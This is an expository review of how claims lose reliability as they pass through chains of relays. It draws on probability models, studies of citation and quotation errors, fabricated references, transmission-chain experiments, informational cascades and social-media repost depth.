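*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) starts from a dispute between C. I. Lewis and Hans Reichenbach over whether a belief can rest on an endless series of merely probable reasons. Lewis thought that the belief's probability would shrink to zero unless the series ended in a reason that was certain. Reichenbach answered that Lewis had left out a term for the chance that a belief is true even when the reason for it is false. Hooper's multiplication leaves out the same term.

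Atkinson and Peijnenburg work through an example about a bacterium called Barbara. A bacterium has a certain trait with probability 99% if her mother had it and 4% if her mother did not. With ten generations between Barbara and a founding ancestor, Barbara's probability of having the trait is 74% if the ancestor's was 70%, and 88% if the ancestor's was 95%. With a hundred generations between them, it is 80% in both cases, because the result then depends only on the rates of inheritance.

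Atkinson and Peijnenburg welcome this result because it means that a belief can have a definite probability without a certain foundation. But if Barbara's chance of having the trait is 80% whatever her ancestor was like, examining her reveals almost nothing about that ancestor. A bacterium that copies her mother's trait is like an agent that relays a message, so the last message in a long chain of relays likewise reveals almost nothing about the pump.

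An ancestor's influence does not always fade away as the chain grows. In one of the paper's examples, the links get closer to perfect the further back they are, quickly enough that half the ancestor's influence survives however long the chain becomes. A long chain can therefore preserve a claim if nearly all its links are nearly perfect.

### When the links differ

Some relays are more careful than others. A relay with error rate *e* multiplies the lead over a coin toss by 1 − 2*e*, and the order of the relays doesn't matter. A relay that gets one message in five wrong removes 40% of the lead, about as much as five relays at 5% or twenty-five at 1%. A relay that is right only half the time removes all of it, and later relays can't restore it, however careful they are.

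Relays may also change "working" to "failed" more often than the reverse, because a failure is news. Suppose each link changes "working" to "failed" 10% of the time and "failed" to "working" 1% of the time. By Jackson and colleagues' formula for this case, a message after ten links reads "failed" 94% of the time if the pump has failed and 63% of the time if it is working. A "failed" message therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises the agent's credence that the pump has failed from 10% to 14%. A "working" message is much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 6 in favor of the pump working, and lowers that credence to about 2%. The agent should discount the two messages differently even though they came through the same hands.

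#### Relays that pass on only bad news

Jackson and colleagues also let a message's content affect whether people pass it on. In an extreme case, everyone in the chain, including the engineer, speaks only to report a failure. Each still gets the message wrong 5% of the time. A relay who mishears "failed" as "working" says nothing, so the mistake ends the chain instead of reversing the message, and only the engineer can start a false alarm.

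Over ten links, an alarm gets through in about 60% of real failures and about 3% of other cases. The likelihood ratio is still 19, the same as for the engineer alone, so the agent's credence is 68% when an alarm arrives. The only damage is that some alarms never arrive. Silence is now evidence too, and lowers the agent's credence from 10% to about 4%.

This assumes that relays never raise an alarm of their own. If each later relay who has heard no alarm raises a false one 1% of the time, the credence after ten links is 41% instead of 68%. An agent that reads only alarming reports therefore needs to know whether its sources only choose which alarms to pass on or sometimes raise false ones.

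#### A relay that checks

Suppose the news reaches the newsletter's editor through two links, the engineer and the colleague, and by then supports a credence of 51%. Before printing it, the editor calls the control room, whose instruments are right 90% of the time and make errors independently of the engineer. She prints the item only if the instruments confirm it. A reader who knows this can multiply the odds by 9 and reach a credence of just over 90%, which is higher than the engineer's word alone would justify. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the editor also has information about the pump that didn't come through the engineer.

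If she instead calls the colleague and asks him to repeat what he said, she removes the risk that she misheard him. The credence then stays at 51% rather than falling to 41%, as it would with an ordinary third link, but the call cannot raise it above 51%. Either call might appear in the newsletter as "we have confirmed".

#### Dates and sums

A yes-or-no message has only one way to be wrong. A date or a sum of money has many, and this makes a large difference to the discount. Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages*, a chapter of his main treatise on probability, imagines that somebody draws one ticket from an urn of *m* tickets and that a chain of *r* witnesses passes on its number. Each witness repeats the number correctly with probability *p* and otherwise picks evenly among the others. The probability that the number is right at the end is

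1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*) × ((*mp* − 1)/(*m* − 1))ʳ

As the chain grows, this probability falls towards 1/*m*, the probability of that ticket before anybody spoke. The formula reduces to the yes-or-no formula with two tickets and to *p*ʳ, the product rule, with infinitely many. Hooper's multiplication is therefore right for a claim so specific that nobody could arrive at it by mistake.

With 100 tickets and ten witnesses who are each right 95% of the time, the report raises the probability from 1% to 60%. The same number of links with the same error rate raised the probability in the pump example only from 10% to 19%. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, explains why, using a 100-ticket lottery and a single witness who tells the truth 75% of the time. If number 1 did not win, the witness must both speak falsely and choose number 1 from 99 possible falsehoods. The likelihood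 ratio is therefore 297, and the 1% prior chance of the reported result does not make the witness less credible.

A claim can also be improbable because another outcome is more likely. McGrew considers a lottery weighted so that number 1 has a 75% chance of winning. If the witness names number 2, the probability that number 2 won rises from about 0.25% to 43%, but the probability that the witness told the truth falls from 75% to the same 43%.

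All this assumes that every wrong value is equally likely, and Laplace warned that this is not so when some tickets resemble the right one. Someone copying 1204 is more likely to write 1240 than 1733. If relays tend to round sums to the nearest thousand, a report of exactly £5,000 deserves much less credit than one of £4,870.

### Trust discounting

Computer scientists have built the discount into systems that take advice from other systems. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* (Jøsang, 2001) describes an opinion by three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A fourth number, the base rate, is the share of the uncertainty that counts in the claim's favour. When the agent needs a single probability, it multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate and adds the result to the belief.

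An agent discounts advice by multiplying the adviser's belief and disbelief by its own trust in the adviser, and counting the remainder as uncertainty. In Jøsang's example, a judge has 0.9 trust in a witness who expresses 0.9 belief in a claim, so she ends up with 0.81 belief, 0.19 uncertainty and no disbelief. A second witness, whom she distrusts, leaves her completely uncertain, however sure that witness is. This method multiplies belief much as Hooper multiplied certainty, but it doesn't treat the lost belief as evidence that the claim is false.

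A relay that flips a message 5% of the time behaves like one that copies it faithfully 90% of the time and tosses a coin otherwise, so it corresponds to a trust of 0.9. If the base rate is 50%, the operator gives the same answers as the relay formula. For the pump, which has a base rate of 10%, the operator gives 41% after ten links, while the correct answer in the relay model is 19%.

The relay model and Jøsang's operator differ over whether a surprising message should lower trust in the chain. In the relay model, a broken chain produces "failed" half the time, although real failures are rare. When "failed" arrives, the probability that the message came through intact therefore falls from 35% to about 10%. Jøsang's operator leaves trust in the chain unchanged. That is correct if a garbled message reads "failed" only as often as pumps really fail, and the operator agrees with Laplace's formula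 for one of ten equally likely tickets for the same reason. It sets trust too high when garbling tends to produce alarms. Jøsang concedes that discounting has no physical counterpart to copy and can be interpreted in other ways.

### When depth is a good guide

In the same year as Hooper's paper, the mathematician John Craig published a theory that time and distance by themselves weaken testimony. He calculated that the written evidence for the Gospels would lose all credibility in 3150. Prevost and Lhuilier objected that a witness a thousand miles away would be as credible as one nearby if his voice could carry that far. They argued that distance matters only because it adds witnesses. By the same reasoning, witnesses matter only because they may add errors, so the number of hands is a proxy for the error rates of the links.

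When each hand's error rate is small, the combined effect depends almost entirely on the sum of the rates. Multiplying the number of hands by a typical error rate estimates that sum fairly well if the hands are similar, such as a series of typists or repeated summaries by one model. The estimate is poor if one careless hand is much more error-prone than the rest, or if someone along the way has checked the claim.

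An average error rate can also mislead an agent that doesn't know what sort of chain it has. Suppose all ten links have an error rate of 1% or all ten have 9%, and the two cases are equally likely. The average is still 5%, but the right credence for the pump is 24%, not 19%, because the 1% chain is more reliable than a 5% chain by a wider margin than the 9% chain is less reliable.

Not knowing which kind of error is more common is a more serious problem. If the agent knows the error rates exactly, it can compensate for longer chains by consulting more of them, as long as they start from independent sources. At an error rate of 5%, ten extra links require about eight times as many chains. But Jackson and colleagues prove that if the agent is even slightly unsure how the two kinds of error compare, no number of chains will make it certain. If many messages say "failed", the pump might have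 failed, or the relays might tend to change other messages to "failed". As the chains get longer, the amount the agent can learn from even an unlimited number of them shrinks to nothing.

*Learning through the Grapevine* (2018) recommends giving less weight to distant sources when a reader can trace the chain. When nobody can trace it, the paper recommends limiting how many people each user can pass messages to. An agent can follow the first recommendation by looking for a report closer to the engineer, which helps even if the agent never learns the error rates. If it has to use the long chain, it needs a figure for *e*. To get one, somebody has to compare copies with their originals, as researchers have done for scholarly citations.

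## How often do scholarly citations change what the source said?

A scholarly citation passes on a claim and names its source, so anyone with both papers can compare them and see what changed. This is seldom possible with a conversation. Medical researchers have been making these comparisons since the 1980s. They distinguish citation errors, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number, from quotation errors, in which a paper credits a source with something the source doesn't support, whether in exact words or in paraphrase.

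Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations published between 1984 and 2022. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations contain an error and that 8.0% contain a major one, meaning that the source does not support the claim at all. For example, one paper stated that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but the sources it cited never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error leaves the main claim standing, as when a paper referred to "42 patients" but its source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In most of the studies, two people judged each quotation independently, and agreement between judges was good where it was reported.

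The total also includes secondary quotations, in which a paper cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another source. They make up about 5% of quotations in the studies that counted them. These count as errors because the citation doesn't show where the finding came from, even though the claim itself may be accurate. The 16.9% figure therefore somewhat overstates how often the content changes.

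The error rate shows no trend in four decades. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier analysis by the same two researchers (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported higher rates, 25.4% for all errors and 11.9% for major ones, because it counted differently. It mostly divided errors by references, but a paper cites each of its references 1.56 times on average and can misquote it each time. The 2025 analysis divided errors by quotations, estimating the number of quotations where a study had not reported it. With this method, the 28 studies in the 2015 analysis have an error rate of 17.0%.

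These figures may themselves have been distorted when cited. Schneider (2025), in *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*, quotes a speech in which the journal editor Holden Thorp said that "17% of citations in the general literature misrepresent the findings" of the cited paper. Schneider, who studies quotation errors, directs readers to the new meta-analysis. If Thorp meant that study, his statement applied a result about medicine to the general literature and omitted that about half of the errors are minor.

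### Thirteen million pairs of sentences

Checking quotations by hand is slow, so Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, automated the comparison. They started from about 42 million English-language papers and kept sentences that give background and end with a single reference in brackets, so that the whole sentence could be credited to one source. A classifier picked the sentences in the cited paper that state results or conclusions. Another model, trained on pairs of sentences that people had rated, scored how closely the information in each of these matched the citing sentence, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (completely the same). Since a citation rarely shows which sentence it relies on, they took the highest score as its fidelity, which favours the citing paper.

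This produced about 13 million pairs, with most scores near 3.5, between "somewhat similar" and "mostly the same". A middling score doesn't necessarily mean a mistake, because a short or general summary also loses information. A pair can also score high despite an important change in meaning. In one pair that scores 4.1, the original paper reports that music and speech during pregnancy are "associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours in children, while the citing paper says they "might prevent" autistic traits, which turns an association into a possible cause.

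Chen and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a citation moves the score when the others stay the same:

| Feature of the citation | Change in fidelity (points) |
|---|---|
| The citing paper is in biology rather than physics | +0.245 |
| The citing paper is in medicine rather than physics | +0.231 |
| Both papers are in the same field | +0.029 |
| The cited paper is free to read | +0.024 |
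| The papers share an author | +0.017 |
| Each further mention of the same source in the paper | −0.016 |
| Each further year between the two papers | −0.007 |

Fidelity was also lower when the first author was more senior, and highest for medium-sized teams. Most of these differences are tiny, and all the features together explain only about 5% of the variation in scores. The large figures for biology and medicine may partly come from the method, because Chen and colleagues used medical abstracts to train the classifier that finds results and conclusions. An agent that knew only a citation's field, age and authors would therefore have little basis for deciding whether to trust it, and would have to open the source.

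### Two steps, and then five

The same researchers also tested what they call the telephone effect, after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. They found about 50,000 pairs of papers that cite the same claim from the same original paper. One paper in each pair cites only the original, while the other also cites an intermediary paper that had cited the original. Both papers in a pair come from the same field and year.

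Papers that also cited an intermediary described the original less faithfully, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. That difference is small, but the scores also vary little, with a typical citation about 0.26 points from the score its features predict. By the estimates in the table, citing work that is eight or nine years older lowers the score by about the same amount.

Chen and colleagues also found that when the intermediary described the original less faithfully, the later paper tended to do so too. This fits the idea that authors pick up other people's distortions, but it is only a correlation, and they don't report its size. It could also arise because some findings are hard to put in a sentence, so the intermediary and the later paper would both describe them badly. The 0.06-point gap is better evidence because both papers in a pair cite the same claim. But authors who rely on intermediaries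 may be less careful to begin with, and citing a paper doesn't prove that they read it.

On the other hand, this test includes only papers that cite the original. It leaves out authors who took a claim from an intermediary and cited only that, and they are the most exposed to the intermediary's mistakes. Some authors who cite the original may never have opened it. Chen and colleagues mention a study by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who modelled how misprints spread through the reference lists of physics papers and estimated that authors copy 70 to 90% of citations from other papers' lists. If that is roughly right, a claim has often passed through more hands than its reference shows.

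Nearly all the other evidence covers a single step, so any rate for a longer chain is an extrapolation. Suppose each of five papers takes a claim from the one before, and each has an 8% chance of a major error, whatever happened earlier. The chance that none of the five makes a major error is 0.92⁵, or 66%. But the 8% is an average over very different studies, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that the rate in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 26%. The chance of no major errors in five steps is 90% at the low end of that range and 22% at the high end.

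The assumptions are also doubtful. The error rate may be higher for a claim that an earlier paper has already garbled, or lower if somebody along the way goes back to the original. Nor can the 8% serve as *e* in the relay formula, where an error turns a message into its opposite. In many major citation errors, the cited source doesn't address the question, so the claim may still be true, but the reader has only the citing author's word for it.

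For a single citation, though, the 8% figure is useful to an agent because it measures how often a source fails to support the claim a later paper cites it for. A reader who knows nothing else about a medical citation can expect the source to at least partly support the claim about 92% of the time.

### How a "may" became a fact

Following one claim through every paper that repeats it makes it easier to see what happens along whole chains of citations. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) does this for a claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. Many papers stated that β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this claim, along with the 675 citations they used to support their statements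 about it.

He then counted 220,553 citation paths supporting the claim. A citation path is a route from one paper to another through the papers they cite. Paths multiply quickly. If every paper cites two earlier ones, ten rounds of citation produce 1,024 paths, all of which may end at the same experiment. The number of paths therefore reflects how much authors have discussed a claim, and is a very poor measure of how much evidence there is for it.

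The relevant evidence came from ten papers with original data. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, 28 of 35 patients had no affected muscle fibres, and the other seven had five or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands. The four supportive papers still received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers, which Greenberg calls citation bias. Rival groups ignoring each other doesn't fully explain this, because two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones.

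Amplification is his term for the growth of support through papers that contain no data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supporting citations grew sevenfold and the number of supporting paths 777-fold. A single review article lay on 63% of the paths. The critical view had received only 21 citations. Later authors left out the critical data, though nobody had refuted them.

The third distortion, invention, covers several ways in which citing a paper can create a fact. One example concerns whether β amyloid builds up before the other damage in the muscle, as it must if it causes that damage. An early paper suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it as support for stating that the deposits precede another kind of damage, although no experiment had settled the question in between. Of the 37 citations used to support statements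 about this timing, nine led to papers that didn't address it.

In another case, a paper found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Three papers cited these results as confirming the claim. Within ten years, those three citations were part of 7,848 citation paths supporting the claim.

A discount for depth is meant to account for invention, and counting each source only once keeps amplification from misleading an agent. Citation bias is harder to guard against, because an agent that did both correctly would still believe the claim too strongly if the six critical papers never reached it. In a simulation, Greenberg added citations to comparable critical work wherever a paper had supported the claim. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked among the authorities in the network, by a method like the one search engines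 use to rank web pages.

Greenberg did no experiments to test whether the claim is true. He chose a single claim in his own specialty, so his percentages don't show how common such networks are. He also found citation bias or invention in eight of the nine funded grant proposals he obtained from the US National Institutes of Health.

### Five sentences about hospital patients

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who had gone through the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. Porter and Jick found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. The letter did not cover people who take opioids at home for months or years.

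*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) traced 608 later citations of a five-sentence letter. Other letters that the journal published around the same time had a median of 11. Of the citing articles, 439 (72%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", had already left out both the hospital and the patients' lack of a history of addiction. The journal did not put its full archive online until 2010, so many people who cited the letter may never have read the text below the title.

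Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by calming doctors' fears about prescribing. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, doubt that the letter alone profoundly affected medical care, but see its use as typical of how drug companies and others swayed opinion.

The 81% omission rate is far above the average for medical quotations, partly because researchers pick notorious sources to study. Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of single sources from their analysis for that reason. The letter is therefore a poor guide to the typical citation, but a better one to what can happen when a short, convenient statement becomes popular. This matters for agents, which are more likely to encounter a statement cited 608 times than one cited 11 times.

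### References to papers that do not exist

Anyone who doubts the opioid claim can look up the letter and see what it left out, but nobody can look up a cited paper that doesn't exist. In *Fabricated citations*, a research letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) searched for such references in almost 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023. They compared each of the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier with the record for that identifier, then searched four large databases for the ones that didn't match. They classed a reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained the cited title.

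An AI-assisted audit of biomedical papers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Possible causes include language models, which readily produce plausible references, deliberate fraud, and companies that sell fake manuscripts. In one paper about surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) notes that these named real urologists as authors. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Other articles had already cited some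 of the fabricated works.

The true number is probably higher. Human reviewers confirmed 91% of a sample of the references that the system had flagged, but nobody measured how many it missed, and it skipped every reference without an identifier. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of references that matched no known title before language models came into wide use, and treated any later excess as invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in a sample from the same archive of biomedical papers, about twenty times the rate that Topaz and colleagues found late that year. Across that archive and three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review), the study estimates almost 147,000 invented references in 2025.

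Phantom citations are easy to miscount. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported a rate of 17% in surveys of AI research, then corrected it. Most of the 17% came from errors in extracting and classifying the references, and a check against the surveys' source files gave about 0.14%.

Fabricated references are much rarer than distorted ones, even by the higher estimates, but they call for a different response. A reader can correct a distorted claim by going back to the source, but a fabricated reference has no source to check. The claim may still be true, but the reference adds no evidence for it. A short citation chain doesn't help, because the reader only appears to be one step from a study. An agent should therefore treat the claim as the citing author's unsupported word, and it has some reason to doubt the paper's other references too.

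An agent can check whether a paper exists more quickly than whether it supports a claim, provided the agent looks for the paper itself rather than citations to it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. That was reasonable for old or obscure works that no database holds, but an invented title would also pass once enough authors had copied it.

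## What happens to rumours and news as people pass them on?

Researchers can seldom check a rumour against its source as they can a citation, so psychologists study retelling through experiments. In a transmission-chain experiment, one person reads something and reproduces it for a second person, who sees only that version and reproduces it for a third. The researcher keeps every version and can see where each detail changed or disappeared.

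The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in *Remembering* (1932). He had British participants pass along a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts". The story grew shorter, and what remained came to resemble stories the participants already knew. For example, canoes became boats. Bartlett concluded that people reconstruct what they remember, partly from what they already believe. If so, relays do not err at random, and several with the same background will tend to push a claim in the same direction.

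### Ten conversations about a chemical

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier applied Bartlett's method to conversations about triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent whose safety is controversial. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with different views of triclosan, then discussed it with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to the third, and so on. The researchers ran 15 chains, most with about ten people, and tracked 61 items of information through the transcripts.

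In the chain described in most detail, the first person mentioned 30 items. Thirteen reached the next conversation, and three reached the last one, all three distorted. People along the way added seven items, and two of those also reached the last conversation.

Across all the chains, the loss was heaviest at the first two positions. After that, each item had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step, so about half of the remaining items were lost every three steps. The risk of distortion stayed about the same along the chain. Whether an item was a side effect or a personal anecdote, for example, made no detectable difference to its chance of disappearing.

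The chains also grew less alike. On average, 53% of the items in one chain's conversation were missing from another's at the first position, and 87% were missing by the tenth. Two people at the ends of long chains could therefore give accounts with little in common, even though both accounts came from the same six articles.

Negative statements about triclosan survived retelling better than positive ones. According to the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, about 24% of the negative statements remained at the tenth position, but only 11% of the positive ones. People who thought triclosan dangerous tended to pass on more of the bad news, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners moved their own opinions towards the tone of what they heard. In computer simulations of this process, a neutral message introduced to a worried group soon became alarming, and eventually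 reflected only what the group had thought beforehand.

### Shorter and shorter summaries

People usually shorten a story when they pass it on, and shortening loses details even in a single retelling. To separate the effect of shortening from that of repeated retelling, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, paid online workers to summarise 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long. In the chains, one worker cut the abstract to 1,000 characters, another cut that summary to 500, and others continued to 250, 125 and finally 64 characters, about the length of a headline. In the control group, workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstract. Each abstract had eight chains and eight control summaries at every length, so a difference between the groups at the same length measures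 the effect of the chain.

Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors then had other workers judge whether each summary gave particular facts in full, in part or not at all, or contradicted them. The chains did worse than the controls, especially at stating the study's conclusion in full. The paper gives that gap as more than 15 percentage points in one passage and about 25 in another. Minor details held up better. At 64 characters, facts about who took part in the study made up 29% of the fully preserved facts in the chains and 14% in the controls, while conclusions made up 4% in the chains and 13% in the controls.

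In one of the abstracts, coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but the association reversed once the researchers allowed for smoking. The 64-character summary at the end of one chain contradicted this conclusion.

A good summary can help the next person preserve facts. Workers who started from the best of the eight summaries at the previous step preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as workers who started from the abstract, though not the conclusion or the general description of the treatment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a short text in plainer words is easier to summarise than a long one full of jargon. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, because the good summary adds no information about the study.

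In the conversation experiment, most of the loss came early. In the summary experiment, the chance that a surviving fact would make it through the next cut fell with each cut, perhaps because every worker had to halve the text, while the speakers could talk for as long as they wanted. So neither experiment supports applying the same discount at every hand. After the first two hands, the conversations did lose details at close to the constant rate in the relay formula, but a claim can lose most of its details and still be true.

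### Politics at second hand

Carlson (2019), in *Through the Grapevine*, followed political information from official reports to news articles and then to messages that ordinary people wrote about the articles, and found that such messages differ from the news. In one of her studies, according to WashU's *Talking politics*, participants read an article about the 2016 presidential candidates and summarized it as if for somebody else. In her later book, according to WashU's *Through the Grapevine*, she argues that as information passes from person to person, it becomes sparser, more biased, less accurate and more likely to move people to political action.

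In a second experiment, with a nationally representative sample, Carlson randomly gave people either a news article or another person's message about it. Those who got a message generally learned fewer facts. But according to PoliSciData's summary of the results, people whose message came from someone both knowledgeable and politically like-minded learned about as many facts as those who read the article, though they formed different opinions. Every message added one hand between the reader and the event, so the amount of information lost depended on who wrote it.

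Such informants may be rare in everyday life. Carlson mentions ongoing work with Jaime Settle suggesting that people are uncomfortable talking about politics with those who know more than they do, and avoid it.

### When people copy decisions

People can also mislead each other without distorting anything. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described informational cascades, in which people sensibly ignore their own evidence after seeing what others have chosen.

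Suppose a hundred engineers decide one after another whether to replace a pump that has a 50% chance of having failed. Each runs her own test, which is right two times in three, and can see what the earlier engineers decided but not their test results.

The first engineer follows her test. The second can tell from the first one's decision what that test showed. If her own result agrees, she makes the same decision. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out, and we can assume she follows her own. Suppose the first two both replace the pump, but the third engineer's test shows that it is working. The first two results each have a likelihood ratio of 2, so together they make the odds of a failure 4 to 1. Her own result halves this to 2 to 1, so she should replace the pump anyway. She would have done the same if her test had shown a failure, so the fourth engineer learns nothing from her decision.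 This puts the fourth, and everyone after her, in the same position as the third.

After a hundred identical decisions, the only visible evidence is still the first two tests, which support a credence of 80%. Those two tests are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two engineers start afresh. Cascades are therefore right four times as often as they are wrong, so one in five is wrong. If the engineers had published their test results instead of their decisions, the majority of the hundred results would almost never be wrong.

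Each engineer still does better by joining the cascade than by trusting her own test, which is wrong one time in three. But her test result then never reaches anyone else. An agent that traced each decision back to its source would not discover this, because it would find a hundred separate tests of the pump. It would have to ask what each test showed. Cascades are also fragile. One public inspection that is right 90% of the time and finds the pump working has a likelihood ratio of 9, which outweighs all hundred decisions together.

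Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one holding two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other holding one *a* and two *b*s. A die throw determined which urn was used. Six students took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing a guess about which urn it came from. Each earned two dollars for a correct guess. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds where earlier guesses made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

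Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) later pooled 13 experiments of this kind and found that people trust their own draw too much. The average player went against it only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, although more likely wrong than right would have been enough. This stubbornness costs the player money but helps everyone who comes later, because more of the guesses reveal what the guesser saw.

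### Do false stories pass through more hands?

Researchers who study social media use "cascade" differently, to mean the tree of reposts that grows from one original post. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) collected about 126,000 such trees that appeared on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Each tree spread a story that at least one of six fact-checking organisations had investigated. They measured a tree's depth as the number of reposts in its longest chain.

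Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories spread through longer chains of reposts than true ones. No true story got more than 10 reposts from the original post, while the deepest 0.01% of false cascades went past 19. True stories took about 20 times as long as false ones to reach a depth of 10, and about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. People were also 70% more likely to repost a false story than a true one, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the accounts that first posted them. False stories differed more from what users had recently seen, which may be why people shared them.

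A retweet reproduces the original post word for word, so these stories were false from the start, however many people passed them on. The study shows which stories people choose to pass on. Unlike the transmission chains, it doesn't show how people change a story when they retell it.

Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, asked whether depth is related to falsehood once size is taken into account, since a cascade of 10,000 people can contain a longer chain than a cascade of 50. They sampled the Twitter data so that the true and false cascades had the same sizes. The significant differences between them then disappeared, as Juul reports in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, a set of lecture slides. The same method still found differences between cascades of petitions, videos, pictures and news, so it can detect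 differences in shape.

The slides also give a possible explanation. In simple models of contagion, a more infectious story is more likely to grow large, but among cascades of the same size, infectiousness doesn't affect how likely each shape is. If false stories differ from true ones only in being more infectious, then true and false cascades of the same size should have the same mix of shapes.

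A deep cascade is still somewhat more likely to be false than a shallow one, because it is probably larger, but a reader who knows its size learns nothing more from its depth. One limit of matching true and false cascades by size is that it leaves out any false cascade larger than every true one. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander says that warning users about stories that have come through long chains would slow true and false news equally, so he prefers measures that make people less likely to share false stories, such as prompting them to think about accuracy.

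Researchers have to estimate these depths because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster, even if the user saw the story through somebody else. The 2018 study's method assumes that people repost only from accounts they follow. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, rebuilt more than 40,000 of the same cascades using other assumptions, such as that people tend to repost from whoever shared the story most recently. For cascades of more than about 100 people, the old and new versions had less than a fifth of their links in common on average, and the depths changed too. DeVerna and colleagues did not test whether the gap between true and false stories remains after these changes.

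Some evidence points the other way. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* found that misleading articles spread deeper than mainstream news despite reaching a smaller audience, and that software could tell the two apart using only the shape of their networks. Audience size can't explain that result. But the people who shared misleading articles were also more closely connected to each other, so the software may have been detecting a type of community. A true story that circulated in the same community might produce a similar network.

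### Do people notice a shared source?

People who hear a story several times can avoid error if they notice that every version comes from the same source. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants had to work out an unknown number from the estimates of four computers, which made independent errors. In one version, they saw computer A's estimate directly, along with reports from three intermediaries. Each intermediary had seen A's estimate and one other computer's, and reported the average of the two. The participants knew all this.

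If A's estimate is 140 and the other three are 100, the participant sees 140, 120, 120 and 120. A careful participant can work back to the four original estimates and average them, which gives 110. Someone who simply averages the four reports gets 125, because every report includes A's estimate. Many participants made this mistake, while others corrected for the overlap. Most had the mathematical skill to solve the problem but approached it the wrong way, and their answers improved a great deal when the experimenters drew attention to the underlying estimates.

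*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments that required no arithmetic from participants. In the first, people read four articles predicting that Japan's economy would continue to improve and one predicting that it would not. For some readers, each of the four favourable articles cited a different expert, and for others all four cited the same one. A comparison group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated their agreement with the favourable view from 0 to 100. The other experiments, with 240 participants each, varied the material or the questions.

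| Experiment | Four separate sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| Japan again, with readers asked to identify the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
| Japan again, only readers who had said separate sources were more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles on a bear seen at a school | +23 | +4 |

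The figures are points of agreement above the comparison group. In the first four rows, the gap between separate and shared sources was not statistically significant, although most readers could remember which sources they had seen. The fourth row is weaker evidence than the others because it compares only about 40 people in each group, so it could easily miss a real difference of six points.

In the last row, by contrast, people gave the extra articles almost no weight when every report of the bear came from one student. They evidently can discount a shared source, at least when the question is who saw something. Giving weight to the extra articles is easier to defend with economic forecasts, because four journalists who all cite one expert may have chosen her for being the best. Yousif and colleagues tried to remove that possibility by using student essays, but concede that readers might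 have thought the students had picked the most persuasive source.

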